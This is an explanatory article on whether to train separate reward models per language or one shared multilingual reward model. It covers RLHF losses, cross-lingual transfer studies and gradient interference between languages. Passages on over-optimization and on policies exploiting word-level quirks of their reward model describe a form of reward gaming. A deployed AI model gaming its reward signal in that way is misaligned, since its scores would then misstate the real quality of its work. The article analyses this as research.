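# Separate reward models for each language compared with one shared multilingual reward model

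## Reward models and the ways to build them for many languages

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and scores how good the answer is. Developers use reward models to train a language model, called the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers train and test most reward models in English, as Gureja, Miranda and colleagues noted in *M-REWARDBENCH* (2024). A developer whose users speak many languages must therefore choose whether to train a separate reward model for each language, train one model on data from all of them, or train a model on a single language (usually English) and use it for every language.

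The wider procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes an early version. People first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. People then ranked the model's answers, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict those rankings. Finally, the researchers trained the language model further with reinforcement learning, using scores from the reward model because people could not read every answer the model wrote during training.

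### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt $x$ with two answers. A human or AI judge has marked one answer, $y_w$ (for "winner"), as better than the other, $y_l$ (for "loser").

The pairs contain choices and no scores, so training needs an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the training loss from there. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where the score $r$ can be any number, turns the probability into $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$. Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps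 any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training then looks for the scores under which the recorded choices are as probable as possible, which amounts to making the following quantity small on average over all pairs:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here, $r(x, y_w)$ is the reward model's score for the better answer, $r(x, y_l)$ is its score for the worse one, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

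Suppose the model scores the better answer 2.0 and the worse one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the implied probability of the judge's choice is $\sigma(1.5)$, about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. The slope of the loss is also steeper for the wrongly ordered pair (0.82 against 0.18), so training changes the model most where its ranking differs from the judge's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5.

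In practice, a reward model is a language model with a different last layer. Developers start with a pretrained model, often one already trained to follow instructions, and add a small linear layer that turns the model's final hidden state (the vector it computes at the end of the text) into a single score. Lambert reports that developers commonly make only one pass through the preference data because more passes lead to overfitting.

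Some datasets contain individually rated responses instead of pairs. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained some of their reward models on summaries that people had rated one at a time as good or bad. Such a model learns to classify summaries as good or bad, and its output still serves as a score.

The simplest test of a reward model is its pairwise accuracy on preference pairs held out from training. This is the share of pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher, so random scoring gives about 50%.

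### What the score is for

The most direct way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Wu and colleagues use this method in several analyses to keep the complications of reinforcement learning out of the comparison.

A reward model can also label data for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without calling a reward model during training. Let $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ be the probability that the policy gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. DPO scores an answer by the logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities, which is the difference between their logarithms:

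$$s(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer sets. The loss for one pair is the Bradley-Terry loss again, $-\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)$, with $s$ in the place of the reward model's score. The pairs have to come from somewhere, though, and human labels are expensive. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, took answers in 23 languages from two existing language models and had a reward model decide which answer in each pair was the better one.

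Online reinforcement learning puts the reward model inside the training loop. At each step the policy writes new answers and the reward model scores them. The score is only a stand-in for quality, and a policy that trains against it for too long can find answers that score well and are bad, a failure known as over-optimization. For this reason the training objective usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the reference model:

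$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The algorithm that matters most for the multilingual evidence is REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought into preference training for language models. The policy writes $k$ answers to the same prompt. The advantage of an answer, meaning how much better it did than expected, is its own reward minus the mean reward of the others:

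$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

If four answers have rewards of 3, 1, 2 and 2, the first has an advantage of 3 − 5/3, or about 1.33, the second has about −1.33, and the last two have 0. The update makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. RLOO compares each answer's reward with those of the other samples, so it needs no extra network to predict rewards. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes this type of method as more memory-efficient than the older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for that reason. Dang and colleagues ran RLOO with $k = 2$, so the advantage is the difference between the two rewards.

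A reward model that labels data for DPO scores a fixed set of answers once. In online training with RLOO, it scores new answers as the policy generates them, including kinds of answer that were absent from its own training data. A weakness in one language could therefore do more harm in online training.

### Scores and judges

A developer can also ask a language model to judge answers. The model receives the prompt, one or more answers and some instructions, and writes out a verdict. People call such a model an LLM-as-a-judge or a generative reward model. Gureja and colleagues count it as one of three types of reward model. The others are the classifier type, which outputs a number as described above, and the implicit type, which is a DPO-trained policy whose probability ratios serve as scores.

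Developers can use a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 as a judge just by prompting it, or they can train a model for the job. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) fine-tuned models that take an instruction, an answer, a scoring rubric and a reference answer, and return a score from 1 to 5 with an explanation. The models in *mR3* (2025) reason about an answer before they grade it, and they accept many kinds of rubric in many languages. Some projects use a language-model judge alongside a reward model that outputs a number, as *CroCo* (2026) did in its study of DPO in several languages.

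The difference between judges and number-output models matters here because some of the most direct evidence on separate and shared training comes from judges. The two may start from the same pretrained model, but they learn different tasks. A judge has to produce fluent text and follow a rubric, and researchers often grade it by how closely its scores track reference scores, whereas they would report pairwise accuracy for a number-output model. It seems reasonable to expect languages to help or hinder each other in similar ways in both cases, but that is an assumption. A judge that works from a prompt alone provides even less evidence about the choice between designs, since nobody trained it on preference data in one language or in several.

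### The designs

Suppose a developer has preference pairs in $L$ languages, with $n$ pairs in each.

**Separate reward models.** The developer trains $L$ models, each on only the $n$ pairs in its own language. Few languages have human preference data, so developers often machine-translate the pairs from a language that has them, a method called translate-train. This still produces one model per language, but all the models learn from the same original judgements.

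To build a **shared reward model**, the developer pools all $L \times n$ pairs and trains one model on them. The loss is the same as before, except that the average now covers the pairs from every language, and one set of parameters has to fit them all.

**A single-source reward model.** This design also produces one model, but trains it on only $n$ preference pairs, all in one language. Wu and colleagues call the language of the preference data the source language and the language of the policy the target language. When an English reward model scores Spanish answers, English is the source and Spanish is the target. Wu and colleagues compared this design with same-language reward models and with translate-train. They also tried reward models with two source languages, but did not train one on all of their languages together.

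**Partly shared reward models.** Some designs fall between one model per language and one model for all languages. A developer can group languages by family and train one model per group, such as one for the Romance languages and another for the Slavic ones, which requires fewer than $L$ models. Another option is to keep one large shared model and add a small trainable part for each language, often adapters, which are thin extra layers. A third option is to share only the initial parameters. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, use preference data from several languages to find initial parameters from which a few training steps on a new language give a good reward model. They then adapt these parameters to the target language with as few as 100 preference pairs, so each target language gets its own full reward model.

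The choice between separate and shared reward models is independent of the same choice for policies. One reward model can score answers for many single-language policies, and in principle several reward models can alternate in scoring answers from one multilingual policy. Experiments often vary only one of the two. Dang and colleagues used the same reward model throughout and changed the mixture of languages in the policy's training data, so their results bear on whether preference training in one language improves performance in others, but do not compare separate reward models with a shared one. Zubiaga and colleagues come closer to that comparison. They trained one judge on English, one on Spanish, one on Basque and one on all three, and tested each in all three languages.

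### More data or a closer fit

One argument for a shared reward model is that preference data is scarce. Wu and colleagues point out that text for ordinary language modelling may be easy to find in many languages, but preference data in principle needs human judgements. Developers should also collect new preference data periodically, because a policy that keeps training against an old reward model will over-optimize. This is hard to do in every language. If a good answer in English is still good when translated into Spanish, then an English preference pair also contains information about Spanish, which a separate Spanish model would not use.

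How well one reward model can serve many languages depends on what makes an answer good. Correct arithmetic is correct in any language, but standards for politeness, humour and family advice carry over less well. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that people may judge culture-dependent answers differently across languages. Lin and colleagues design their method on the assumption that each language has its own distribution of preferences, shaped by grammar and culture among other things. A shared model that cannot tell these distributions apart will learn a compromise between them. Any shared model must also divide a limited number of parameters among its languages. The resulting loss in one language is called negative interference, while a gain in one language from training data in another is called positive transfer. The choice between shared and separate models depends on which effect is larger,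 and the answer may well differ between a language with 100,000 preference pairs and one with 100.

A shared model is usually trained on more data than each separate model, so a gain could come from the mix of languages or from the extra examples. Dang and colleagues dealt with the same problem in policy training by preparing two mixtures of 23 languages. One had 50,000 prompts in total, the same number as their English-only set, or about 2,200 per language. The other had 230,000 in total, or 10,000 per language. In Zubiaga and colleagues' experiments, the combined training set was three times the size of each single-language set. It consisted of the same items in three languages, so the shared judge had more text to train on but no new judgements.

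A reward model can be shared across languages only because its base model has already learned them in pretraining, by learning to predict text in many languages with one set of parameters. A few thousand preference pairs are far too few to teach a language. Wu and colleagues used mT5-XL, a multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters, for their summarization experiments, and they attribute a reward model's ability to transfer to a language absent from its preference data to multilingual pretraining.

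The structure of the reward model may explain why. Its last layer computes a score of the form $r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y)$, where $h(x,y)$ is the final hidden state for the prompt and answer and $w$ is a list of weights learned from preference pairs. If the pretrained base model has similar hidden states for an English answer and its Spanish translation, weights that give the English answer a high score will also give the translation a high score, and training on Spanish pairs will change the weights in much the same way as training on English pairs. If the base model has seen little Basque, the hidden state for a Basque answer may contain hardly any information about whether the answer is good, and no choice of $w$ can recover the missing information. This account is simplified, since training usually adjusts the rest of the network too, but it suggests that transfer should be strongest between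 languages that the base model already handles well.

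## How a reward model trained in one language performs in others

If a pretrained model already represents several languages in similar ways, a reward model trained only on English pairs should also score Spanish or Korean answers well. Two 2024 studies tested this and found that it often worked. In many of their comparisons, the English reward model even did better than one trained on the target language. Both studies used models that have since been replaced (mT5, PaLM 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5). *CroCo* reports that a newer reward model built on Qwen3 outperforms the ones that Gureja and colleagues tested in 2024. Later experiments found the opposite result in some settings, most clearly where people judged answers written in the target language.

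### English preference pairs against their translations

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, compared an English reward model with separate reward models for Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, but did not train a shared one. They trained the English model on about 86,000 preference pairs from five public datasets and translated the pairs into the other four languages with a model called X-ALMA, so all five reward models learned from the same judgements. An existing English reward model had labelled more than half of the pairs in the original pool.

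They trained every reward model twice, once from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and once from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which both have about 3 billion parameters. They tested the models on translations of RewardBench, an English benchmark of preference pairs covering ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning (code and mathematics). The overall score is the mean of the four category scores. The table shows overall accuracy in percent, then the English model's lead in two categories in percentage points.

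| Test language | Base model | Target-trained | English-trained | Lead in reasoning | Lead in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Llama | 75.0 | 79.3 (+4.3) | +6.9 | +7.2 |
| Spanish | Qwen | 75.5 | 78.1 (+2.6) | +5.4 | +2.0 |
| Italian | Llama | 73.0 | 79.0 (+6.0) | +9.4 | +7.6 |
| Italian | Qwen | 75.8 | 79.0 (+3.2) | +3.2 | +6.1 |
| Korean | Llama | 67.3 | 71.6 (+4.3) | +12.9 | +0.2 |
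| Korean | Qwen | 68.5 | 72.8 (+4.3) | +12.2 | +2.3 |
| Chinese | Llama | 65.6 | 70.2 (+4.6) | +26.7 | −14.0 |
| Chinese | Qwen | 69.4 | 72.2 (+2.8) | +16.9 | −11.1 |

The English reward model had the higher average in all eight comparisons, but in Chinese its lead comes entirely from the reasoning category. Without that category, it would be 2.8 points behind the Chinese-trained model on Llama and 1.8 points behind on Qwen. In Chinese chat, the English Llama model picked the better answer only 54.7% of the time, hardly more often than chance. Hong and colleagues do not explain this exception.

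The English model was also less accurate in other languages. The Llama version scored 90.0% on the original English benchmark, compared with 79.3% in Spanish and 70.2% in Chinese. Some of that drop may have occurred because translation damaged the test items.

Models trained on the target language also often did worse than models trained on a different non-English language. The Chinese-trained Llama model came last of the five on the Chinese test, behind the models trained on Spanish and Italian (68.8% each) and Korean (67.9%). The Korean-trained Qwen model also came last on the Korean test.

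The advantage of English nearly disappeared in a larger model. In an appendix, Hong and colleagues give results for Qwen2.5-7B. The English reward model scored 0.9 points below the Spanish-trained one in Spanish, but it beat the models trained on the target language by 0.9 points in Italian, 0.6 in Korean and 1.1 in Chinese. At this size, the Spanish-trained model had the best average in Spanish, Italian and Chinese. The abstract of their April 2025 version still gives an average advantage of 3 to 4% for English, but that figure applies only to the 3-billion-parameter models.

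They then tested whether better scoring leads to a better policy. They translated 10,000 prompts into each language, sampled four answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and scored the answers with either the English reward model or the one for that language. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for DPO and trained a separate policy for each language. GPT-4o compared the policies' answers with reference answers from GPT-4 Turbo. Training with the English reward model's labels raised the win rate most in Spanish, by 9.3 percentage points. These policies beat those trained with the target-language reward model's labels in three languages and tied with them in Chinese. The paper also reports an average increase of 9.5%, presumably a relative figure, since an average gain in points cannot exceed the largest one.

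### Does English training disturb the base model less?

Hong and colleagues attribute their result to how fine-tuning changes the base model. They argue that a multilingual base model already has useful representations of many languages, and that training on English preference pairs changes those representations least, so the English reward model keeps more of what the base model learned in pretraining.

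To measure the change, they took passages from BeleBele, a reading-comprehension dataset with the same texts in 122 languages. They ran each passage through a reward model in English, Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese and kept the final hidden state each time. Stacking the five vectors gives a matrix with five rows, which has five singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \dots \geq \sigma_5$. These describe how far the vectors extend along five perpendicular directions. The measure is the share of the largest:

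$$f = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \sigma_3 + \sigma_4 + \sigma_5}$$

If the five vectors are identical, only $\sigma_1$ is above zero and $f = 1$. If they are perpendicular and equally long, $f = 0.2$. If they are equally long and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.9, $f$ is about 0.63, and a similarity of 0.99 gives about 0.85. A high $f$ therefore means the model represents the passage in nearly the same way in every language.

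The English reward models stayed closest to the base model in how uniform their representations were, while the Korean ones shifted furthest towards uniformity. Hong and colleagues call this shift a collapse. It was stronger in Llama than in Qwen, and Llama's reward models trained in the target language were also less accurate.

The evidence for the claim that the base model's representations are worth keeping comes from token embeddings, the vectors a model uses to encode pieces of words. In Llama and Qwen, the lengths of these vectors have similar distributions across the five languages. In OLMo-1B and SmolLM-1.7B, which were pretrained mainly on English, the distribution for English differs from the others. This evidence is indirect, because similar vector lengths do not show that a model understands the languages equally well.

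A more serious problem with the singular-value measure is that similar hidden states for the same text in different languages are also what should make transfer possible. A high $f$ could mean either that the model has lost information or that it represents the same meaning in the same way in every language. Distinguishing these would also require comparing passages with different meanings, or good answers with bad ones.

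In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) trained a reward model to represent English and other languages more similarly. They machine-translated questions and answers from three Reddit forums, with 13,000 to 20,000 training examples per forum, into Korean, Thai and Chinese. Their method, DIAL, trains the reward model on labelled English pairs and adds a second output, the critic, which learns to distinguish English hidden states from target-language ones. The base model learns to produce hidden states that the critic cannot tell apart. The target-language text needs no preference labels.

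Their theoretical argument is a bound on the error in the target language:

$$\epsilon_T \leq \epsilon_S + \tfrac{K}{2} W_1$$

Here $\epsilon_S$ and $\epsilon_T$ are the reward model's errors in the source and target languages, and $K$ limits how fast the model's score can change with its input. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of data, roughly the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to match the other. The critic estimates this distance, and training reduces it.

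Averaged over the nine combinations of forum and language, an ordinary English reward model scored 62.0% and DIAL scored 66.1%, so making the languages harder to tell apart went with better transfer. DIAL also trains the model to keep good and bad answers apart, which may prevent a harmful collapse. The result shows that similarity between languages does not reliably indicate damage, though it does not disprove Hong and colleagues' account.

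The account also predicts that training without English makes a reward model worse in general. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on human judgements. One used English data from a pool of about 32,400 samples, and the other used about 8,100 samples in 13 other languages. On RM-Bench, an English benchmark, the non-English model scored 82.4% and the English model scored 79.9%. On JudgeBench, also in English, the non-English model scored 69.4% and the English model scored 73.7%.

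The non-English model's lead on RM-Bench came from pairs in which the worse answer is longer or more heavily formatted, where it scored 80.0% and the English model scored 71.1%. The English model was more easily misled by length. Different companies recruited the annotators for the two datasets, so the difference may reflect annotation style more than language. Still, a model of this size showed no general loss of performance from non-English training.

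When Wang and colleagues trained policies with RLOO, the English reward model produced a much better policy than the non-English one. Training with the English model raised the score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 62.4 to 87.0, compared with 69.8 for the non-English model. But each policy was trained on the prompts from its own reward model's training set, and all these tests were in English. The experiment also doesn't directly compare shared and separate reward models, because the non-English model is itself shared across 13 languages.

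### Translation errors as a rival explanation

In Hong and colleagues' experiment, all the training pairs except the English ones were machine-translated. If a translation garbles code or drops a negation, the preferred answer may no longer be the better one, and the reward model learns from a wrong label. Such errors alone could give English an advantage. They could also explain the singular values, because a model may have to change more to fit faulty text.

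The pattern of gains fits this explanation fairly well. Training on English helped most on reasoning, where translation can damage code and formulas, and the reasoning gains were largest in Korean and Chinese. The Chinese-trained Llama model scored 86.6% on reasoning in the original English test but only 52.6% in the Chinese version, while the English-trained model fell less, from 95.5% to 79.3%. The Chinese-trained model had therefore kept much of its ability to judge code and mathematics, but could hardly use it in Chinese, the language of its possibly damaged training pairs. A general collapse of representations should have lowered its English reasoning score more.

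Translated test sets can contain errors, which *Cheems* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) avoids by testing reward models on about 2,500 Chinese prompts, each with five answers ranked by people. The researchers trained reward models from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on various existing datasets. A model trained on HH-RLHF, an English dataset of human preferences, scored 75.3% on prompts from public datasets and 74.0% on instructions from real users. One trained on HH-RLHF-cn, whose name suggests it is a Chinese version of the same data, scored 70.4% and 64.6%. English training data can therefore beat a Chinese version even on a test written and judged in Chinese, though errors in the training data may be the cause.

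Translation errors do not always give English reward models the advantage. Wu and Choudhury also translated both their training and test sets, with a different translation model, and got the opposite result. Their target-trained reward models averaged 65.9%, compared with 62.0% for the English ones, and scored higher in eight of nine comparisons and the same in the ninth. Training on both languages was mostly better still. Wu and Choudhury used Gemma-2B, and if it handles Korean and Thai less well than Llama 3.2 or Qwen2.5 do, an English reward model built on it would transfer less well to those languages. Their labels also came from Reddit users' votes, whereas many of Hong and colleagues' came from a reward model.

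A cleaner test would be to translate the English pairs into Chinese and back, train an English reward model on the result, and see whether its accuracy falls to that of the Chinese one. Hong and colleagues did not do this, but Wu and colleagues ran a similar check on different data, the example summaries they used to fine-tune their policies. Fine-tuning on summaries translated from another language made the policies much worse, but using summaries translated from the target language into another and back removed most of that decline. Differences in style between datasets apparently mattered more than translation errors for summaries, though code may well behave differently.

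### Training policies with another language's reward model

Wu and colleagues measured whether the finished policy improved. They trained most of their reward models on human judgements in the original language. For summarization they used Seahorse, a dataset of summaries rated by people, with 14,031 training examples in English and between 7,679 and 8,741 each in German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. For dialogue they used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations ranked by volunteers, with 22,076 training pairs in English, 13,714 in Spanish and 2,627 in Russian.

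They trained one reward model per language and used each to improve policies in every language, either by best-of-n sampling with 64 answers or by reinforcement learning with PPO. PPO did little for dialogue, so they relied on best-of-64 for that task. All win rates compare the improved answers with those of the same policy before a reward model was used, so 50% means no change.

Human judges who knew the language well compared answers in English and Spanish. After PPO, they preferred the policy's English summaries 66.2% of the time when it was trained with the Vietnamese reward model, and 61.4% with the English one. For Spanish summaries, the rate was 65.9% with the English reward model and 62.7% with the Spanish one. In dialogue, the Spanish reward model improved English answers more than the English one did (71.4% against 67.6%), but the English reward model was less effective than the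 Spanish one for Spanish answers (52.0% against 56.4%).

These human comparisons used 250 items per language pair for PPO and 100 for best-of-64, so their margins of error are about 6 and 10 percentage points. They are good evidence that a reward model trained in another language usually helps, but the samples are too small to establish that it helps more than one trained in the target language.

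Language-model judges could compare far more answers than human judges. PaLM-2-L, a large Google model, agreed with the human judges on 65% of English summaries and 66% of Spanish ones, about as often as people agree with each other. When reward models chose the best of 64 summaries and PaLM-2-L judged the results, a reward model trained in another language beat the same-language one in 17 of 30 language pairs. The average win rates were almost equal, at 58.8% for a different language and 58.7% for the same one.

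The English reward model beat each language's own reward model in all five other languages, and no other reward model beat it on English summaries. Wu and colleagues suggest that English may have had more and better annotators. English also had the largest training set.

The ranking of source languages depended heavily on whether the reward model was used for best-of-64 or PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, the Vietnamese reward model gave the worst German summaries under best-of-64, with a win rate of 45.2%, but the best under PPO, with 60.5%. Under PPO it gave the best policy in every language except Vietnamese, although on held-out Vietnamese summaries it was only slightly more accurate than always predicting the more common rating.

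Wu and colleagues found no reliable link between how well a reward model transfers and its source language's share of the pretraining data, grammar or number of ratings, so a developer cannot easily predict the best source language. They recommend English as a reasonable default because it ranked high under best-of-64 and has the most preference data.

A bilingual reward model trained on pooled ratings from English and German, the two best source languages under best-of-64, had an average win rate of 63.4% over the six languages, against 63.2% for the English model and 59.4% for the German one. The bilingual model therefore did about as well as the English model, the better of the two. If this held for other combinations, a developer could pool two languages without having to find out which is the better source, but this was only one combination.

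### Direct transfer or translate-train

Wu and colleagues compared applying a source-language reward model directly to the target language (direct transfer) with translate-train, using Google Translate, on all 30 language pairs. With best-of-64 sampling and PaLM-2-L as the judge, direct transfer had an average win rate of 58.8%, compared with 57.5% for translate-train. Direct transfer also takes fewer resources, since one reward model serves every target language.

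The average combines very different results for different source languages. When English was the source, direct transfer did better, at 64.7% to 58.7%. Over the other 25 pairs, the two methods were within half a percentage point. The table gives win rates in percent for the five pairs with English as the source, and for reward models trained on original ratings in the target language.

| Reward model's training data | German | Spanish | Russian | Turkish | Vietnamese | Mean |
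|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-language ratings | 52.3 | 62.4 | 63.6 | 60.4 | 58.0 | 59.3 |
| English ratings | 56.4 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 67.2 | 63.1 | 64.7 |
| English ratings, with texts translated into the target language | 47.9 | 63.3 | 64.9 | 64.5 | 53.1 | 58.7 |

In the last two rows, as in Hong and colleagues' similar experiment, English data worked better untranslated than translated. The first row shows that English ratings also led to better summaries than ratings from readers of the target language. Hong and colleagues could not test this because they had no original data in the other languages.

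*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) describes several ways to apply a reward learned in English to answers in other languages. The score comes from the probability ratios of a DPO-trained model. One method translates each answer into English before scoring it. Another leaves the answer in its own language but pairs it with an English version of the prompt, so that the model scores it against instructions in the language it was trained on.

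### Do policies exploit word-level quirks?

Wu and colleagues found that, on held-out human ratings, the same-language reward model was the most accurate of the six in every language except Russian. Over the five languages other than English, its accuracy averaged 70.7%, compared with 66.7% for the English model. Yet in all five, best-of-64 sampling produced better summaries with the English model than with the same-language model.

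One hypothesis is that a reward model picks up accidental features of its training language. Suppose good Spanish summaries in the training data often happen to contain a stock phrase. The Spanish reward model learns to score the phrase highly. A Spanish policy can easily produce it, so best-of-64 selects answers that contain it and PPO makes them more common, whether or not they are good summaries. An English reward model may have similar quirks, but they involve English words that a Spanish policy rarely writes. When scoring Spanish summaries, it would have to rely more on features that carry over between languages, such as whether the summary covers the main points.

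To look for such quirks, they tested how well word counts alone predict a reward model's scores. They scored held-out summaries in every language with the six summarization reward models, then fitted a linear regression to predict those scores using only each summary's word counts. The regression's $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that it explains, averaged 0.65 when reward models scored their own language and 0.63 when they scored others.

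The difference is in the predicted direction but very small, and Wu and colleagues give no margin of error for it. Word counts explain nearly two thirds of the variation in both cases. A higher $R^2$ is not necessarily a fault, since a reward model trained in the language may respond to informative words that one trained in another language misses. The test also covers only the reward models, so it does not show that policies learned to use the words those models respond to.

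The translate-train results also fit the hypothesis. This reward model was trained on the same judgements as the English one, but with the text translated into the policy's own language, where it could pick up quirks that the policy could exploit. It led to worse summaries than the English reward model did. Wu and colleagues treat this as weak evidence because translation errors would have the same effect. The larger English training set could also explain why the English reward model did better than one trained on original target-language ratings. The hypothesis has the advantage of explaining both comparisons.

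Another observation supports this. When Wu and colleagues used the target-language reward model as the judge, fewer policies trained with another language's reward model beat the policy trained with the same-language one. A judge that shares the reward model's quirks should favour policies that have learned those quirks. But the reward model would probably favour policies trained to raise its scores anyway.

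Two results do not fit the hypothesis well. English summaries improved most with the English reward model under best-of-64, although the same-language penalty should apply there too. Wu and colleagues also found no clear relation between a policy's win rate and how far PPO had moved it from its starting point, and they saw no sign of over-optimization. If same-language policies were exploiting their reward models, one might expect the policies that moved furthest to do worst.

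The idea is plausible but largely untested. A direct test would find the words a reward model overweights and check whether same-language policies use them more often after training.

### Human judgements collected in the target language

Most of the results in favour of English come from comparisons with translated data, or from evaluating policies rather than the reward models' own accuracy. On the original human judgements in the Seahorse ratings, however, the target-language reward models were more accurate than the English one by an average of 4 percentage points.

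The Chinese study, by Wen and colleagues, found a larger gap. Among existing datasets, English ones did best on its Chinese test. A reward model trained on the strongest, UltraFeedback, scored 76.8% on the public prompts and 74.8% on real user instructions, compared with 72.8% and 68.2% for the best Chinese dataset. Wen and colleagues then collected their own human rankings of Chinese answers to 3,260 prompts. A reward model trained on these rankings alone scored 85.2% and 82.3%.

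Language is only part of the reason. Wen and colleagues also had GPT-4o label a Chinese dataset with almost nine times as many comparisons. A reward model trained on its unfiltered labels scored 77.8% and 74.3%, about the same as one trained on UltraFeedback, which has English text and GPT-4 labels. Training on Chinese text therefore brought almost no benefit when AI provided the labels in both languages, and the improvement came from human judgement of Chinese answers.

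Even this comparison favours the new dataset, because the human annotators followed the same procedure for the training rankings and the test. A model trained on those rankings may have learned the procedure in addition to Chinese readers' preferences. HelpSteer2, an English dataset also annotated by humans, helped less, giving 71.3% and 73.6%. Wen and colleagues did not apply their own procedure to English answers, which would have separated the effect of the language from that of the annotation. They also did not train policies on the competing reward models, so it is unknown whether the more accurate reward model would produce a better policy. In Wu and colleagues' work on summaries, the gain in accuracy did not carry over to the policy.

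Many languages have little original preference data, and transfer from English is less dependable in languages the base model knows poorly. *Relic* (2025) reports that reward models trained on high-resource languages are often unreliable in low-resource Indian languages. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) reports a related pattern in policy training with nine base models, though it did not compare reward models. Training in French produced a 25.6-point gain on French tasks, and training in Spanish came within 1.0 percentage point of that gain. Swahili and Telugu gained more from training data in the language itself. English was often not the best source language, and for two Qwen3 models Bengali transferred best to Chinese.

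Original data can also be too scarce to be worth using alone. Wu and colleagues trained a Russian dialogue reward model on only 2,627 pairs, and it reached 64.4% accuracy on Russian conversations, below the 71.1% from a simple rule based on length. The English reward model, trained on more than eight times as many pairs, reached 76.3%. The Russian test set had only 135 pairs, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the large English dataset was clearly more useful than the small Russian one.

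## Training on several languages together: gains and interference

A developer with a large English preference dataset and a small Russian one can train a single reward model on both. Experiments that compare shared models with separate ones mostly find that sharing gives a small average gain, spread unevenly over the languages. In one study, sharing improved results for Basque but worsened them for English. The evidence is limited because only one of these experiments trained both shared and separate versions of a reward model that outputs a number in more than two languages. That experiment covers mathematics, where the correctness of a step doesn't depend on the language. There seems to be no equivalent comparison for reward models trained on ordinary preference pairs in many languages.

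### How languages help or hinder each other

Pooling can help because much of the judging task is the same in every language, so English preference pairs also help a model learn to judge Russian answers. A model trained on only a few pairs picks up many of their accidental features. If the pairs are independent, this random error shrinks roughly with the square root of their number, so pooling seven equally large datasets that reflect the same preferences would make it about 2.6 times smaller.

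Translated copies of the same pairs add less information than new pairs, since they repeat the same judgements, including any wrong labels. They could still make the model less reliant on particular wording, because a stock phrase that happens to appear in good Spanish answers looks different in Russian.

Pooling can do harm because the languages share one set of parameters. The gradient of a loss is a list of how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, and training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the average loss on pairs in languages A and B. The cosine of the angle between them is

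$$\cos(g_A, g_B) = \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\|g_A\|\,\|g_B\|}$$

A small step of size $\eta$ on language A alone changes the loss in language B by about $-\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$, where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients of the loss in each language. The step lowers the loss in B if the cosine between the gradients is positive and raises it if the cosine is negative, in which case the gradients conflict.

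Suppose a reward model has only two weights, one for an answer's accuracy and one for its length, and both start at zero. In a typical pair in language A, the better answer is 1 unit more accurate and 2 units longer. In language B, it is 1 unit more accurate and 1 unit shorter. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the gradients at the start are

$$g_A = (-0.5,\ -1), \qquad g_B = (-0.5,\ 0.5)$$

Training on either language would increase the weight on accuracy, but the two would move the weight on length in opposite directions. The cosine between their gradients is about −0.32, so the gradients conflict. A step of size 0.4 on A alone lowers the loss in A from 0.69 to 0.31 and raises the loss in B from 0.69 to 0.80. A step of the same size on the average of the two gradients lowers both losses, to 0.51 in A and 0.64 in B. Training on B alone would have lowered B's loss to 0.51. Joint training therefore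 improves both languages, but each improves less than it would with separate training.

Languages can differ in one respect without conflicting overall. If the better answers in B were only a quarter of a unit shorter, the cosine would be about +0.22, and training on A would help B.

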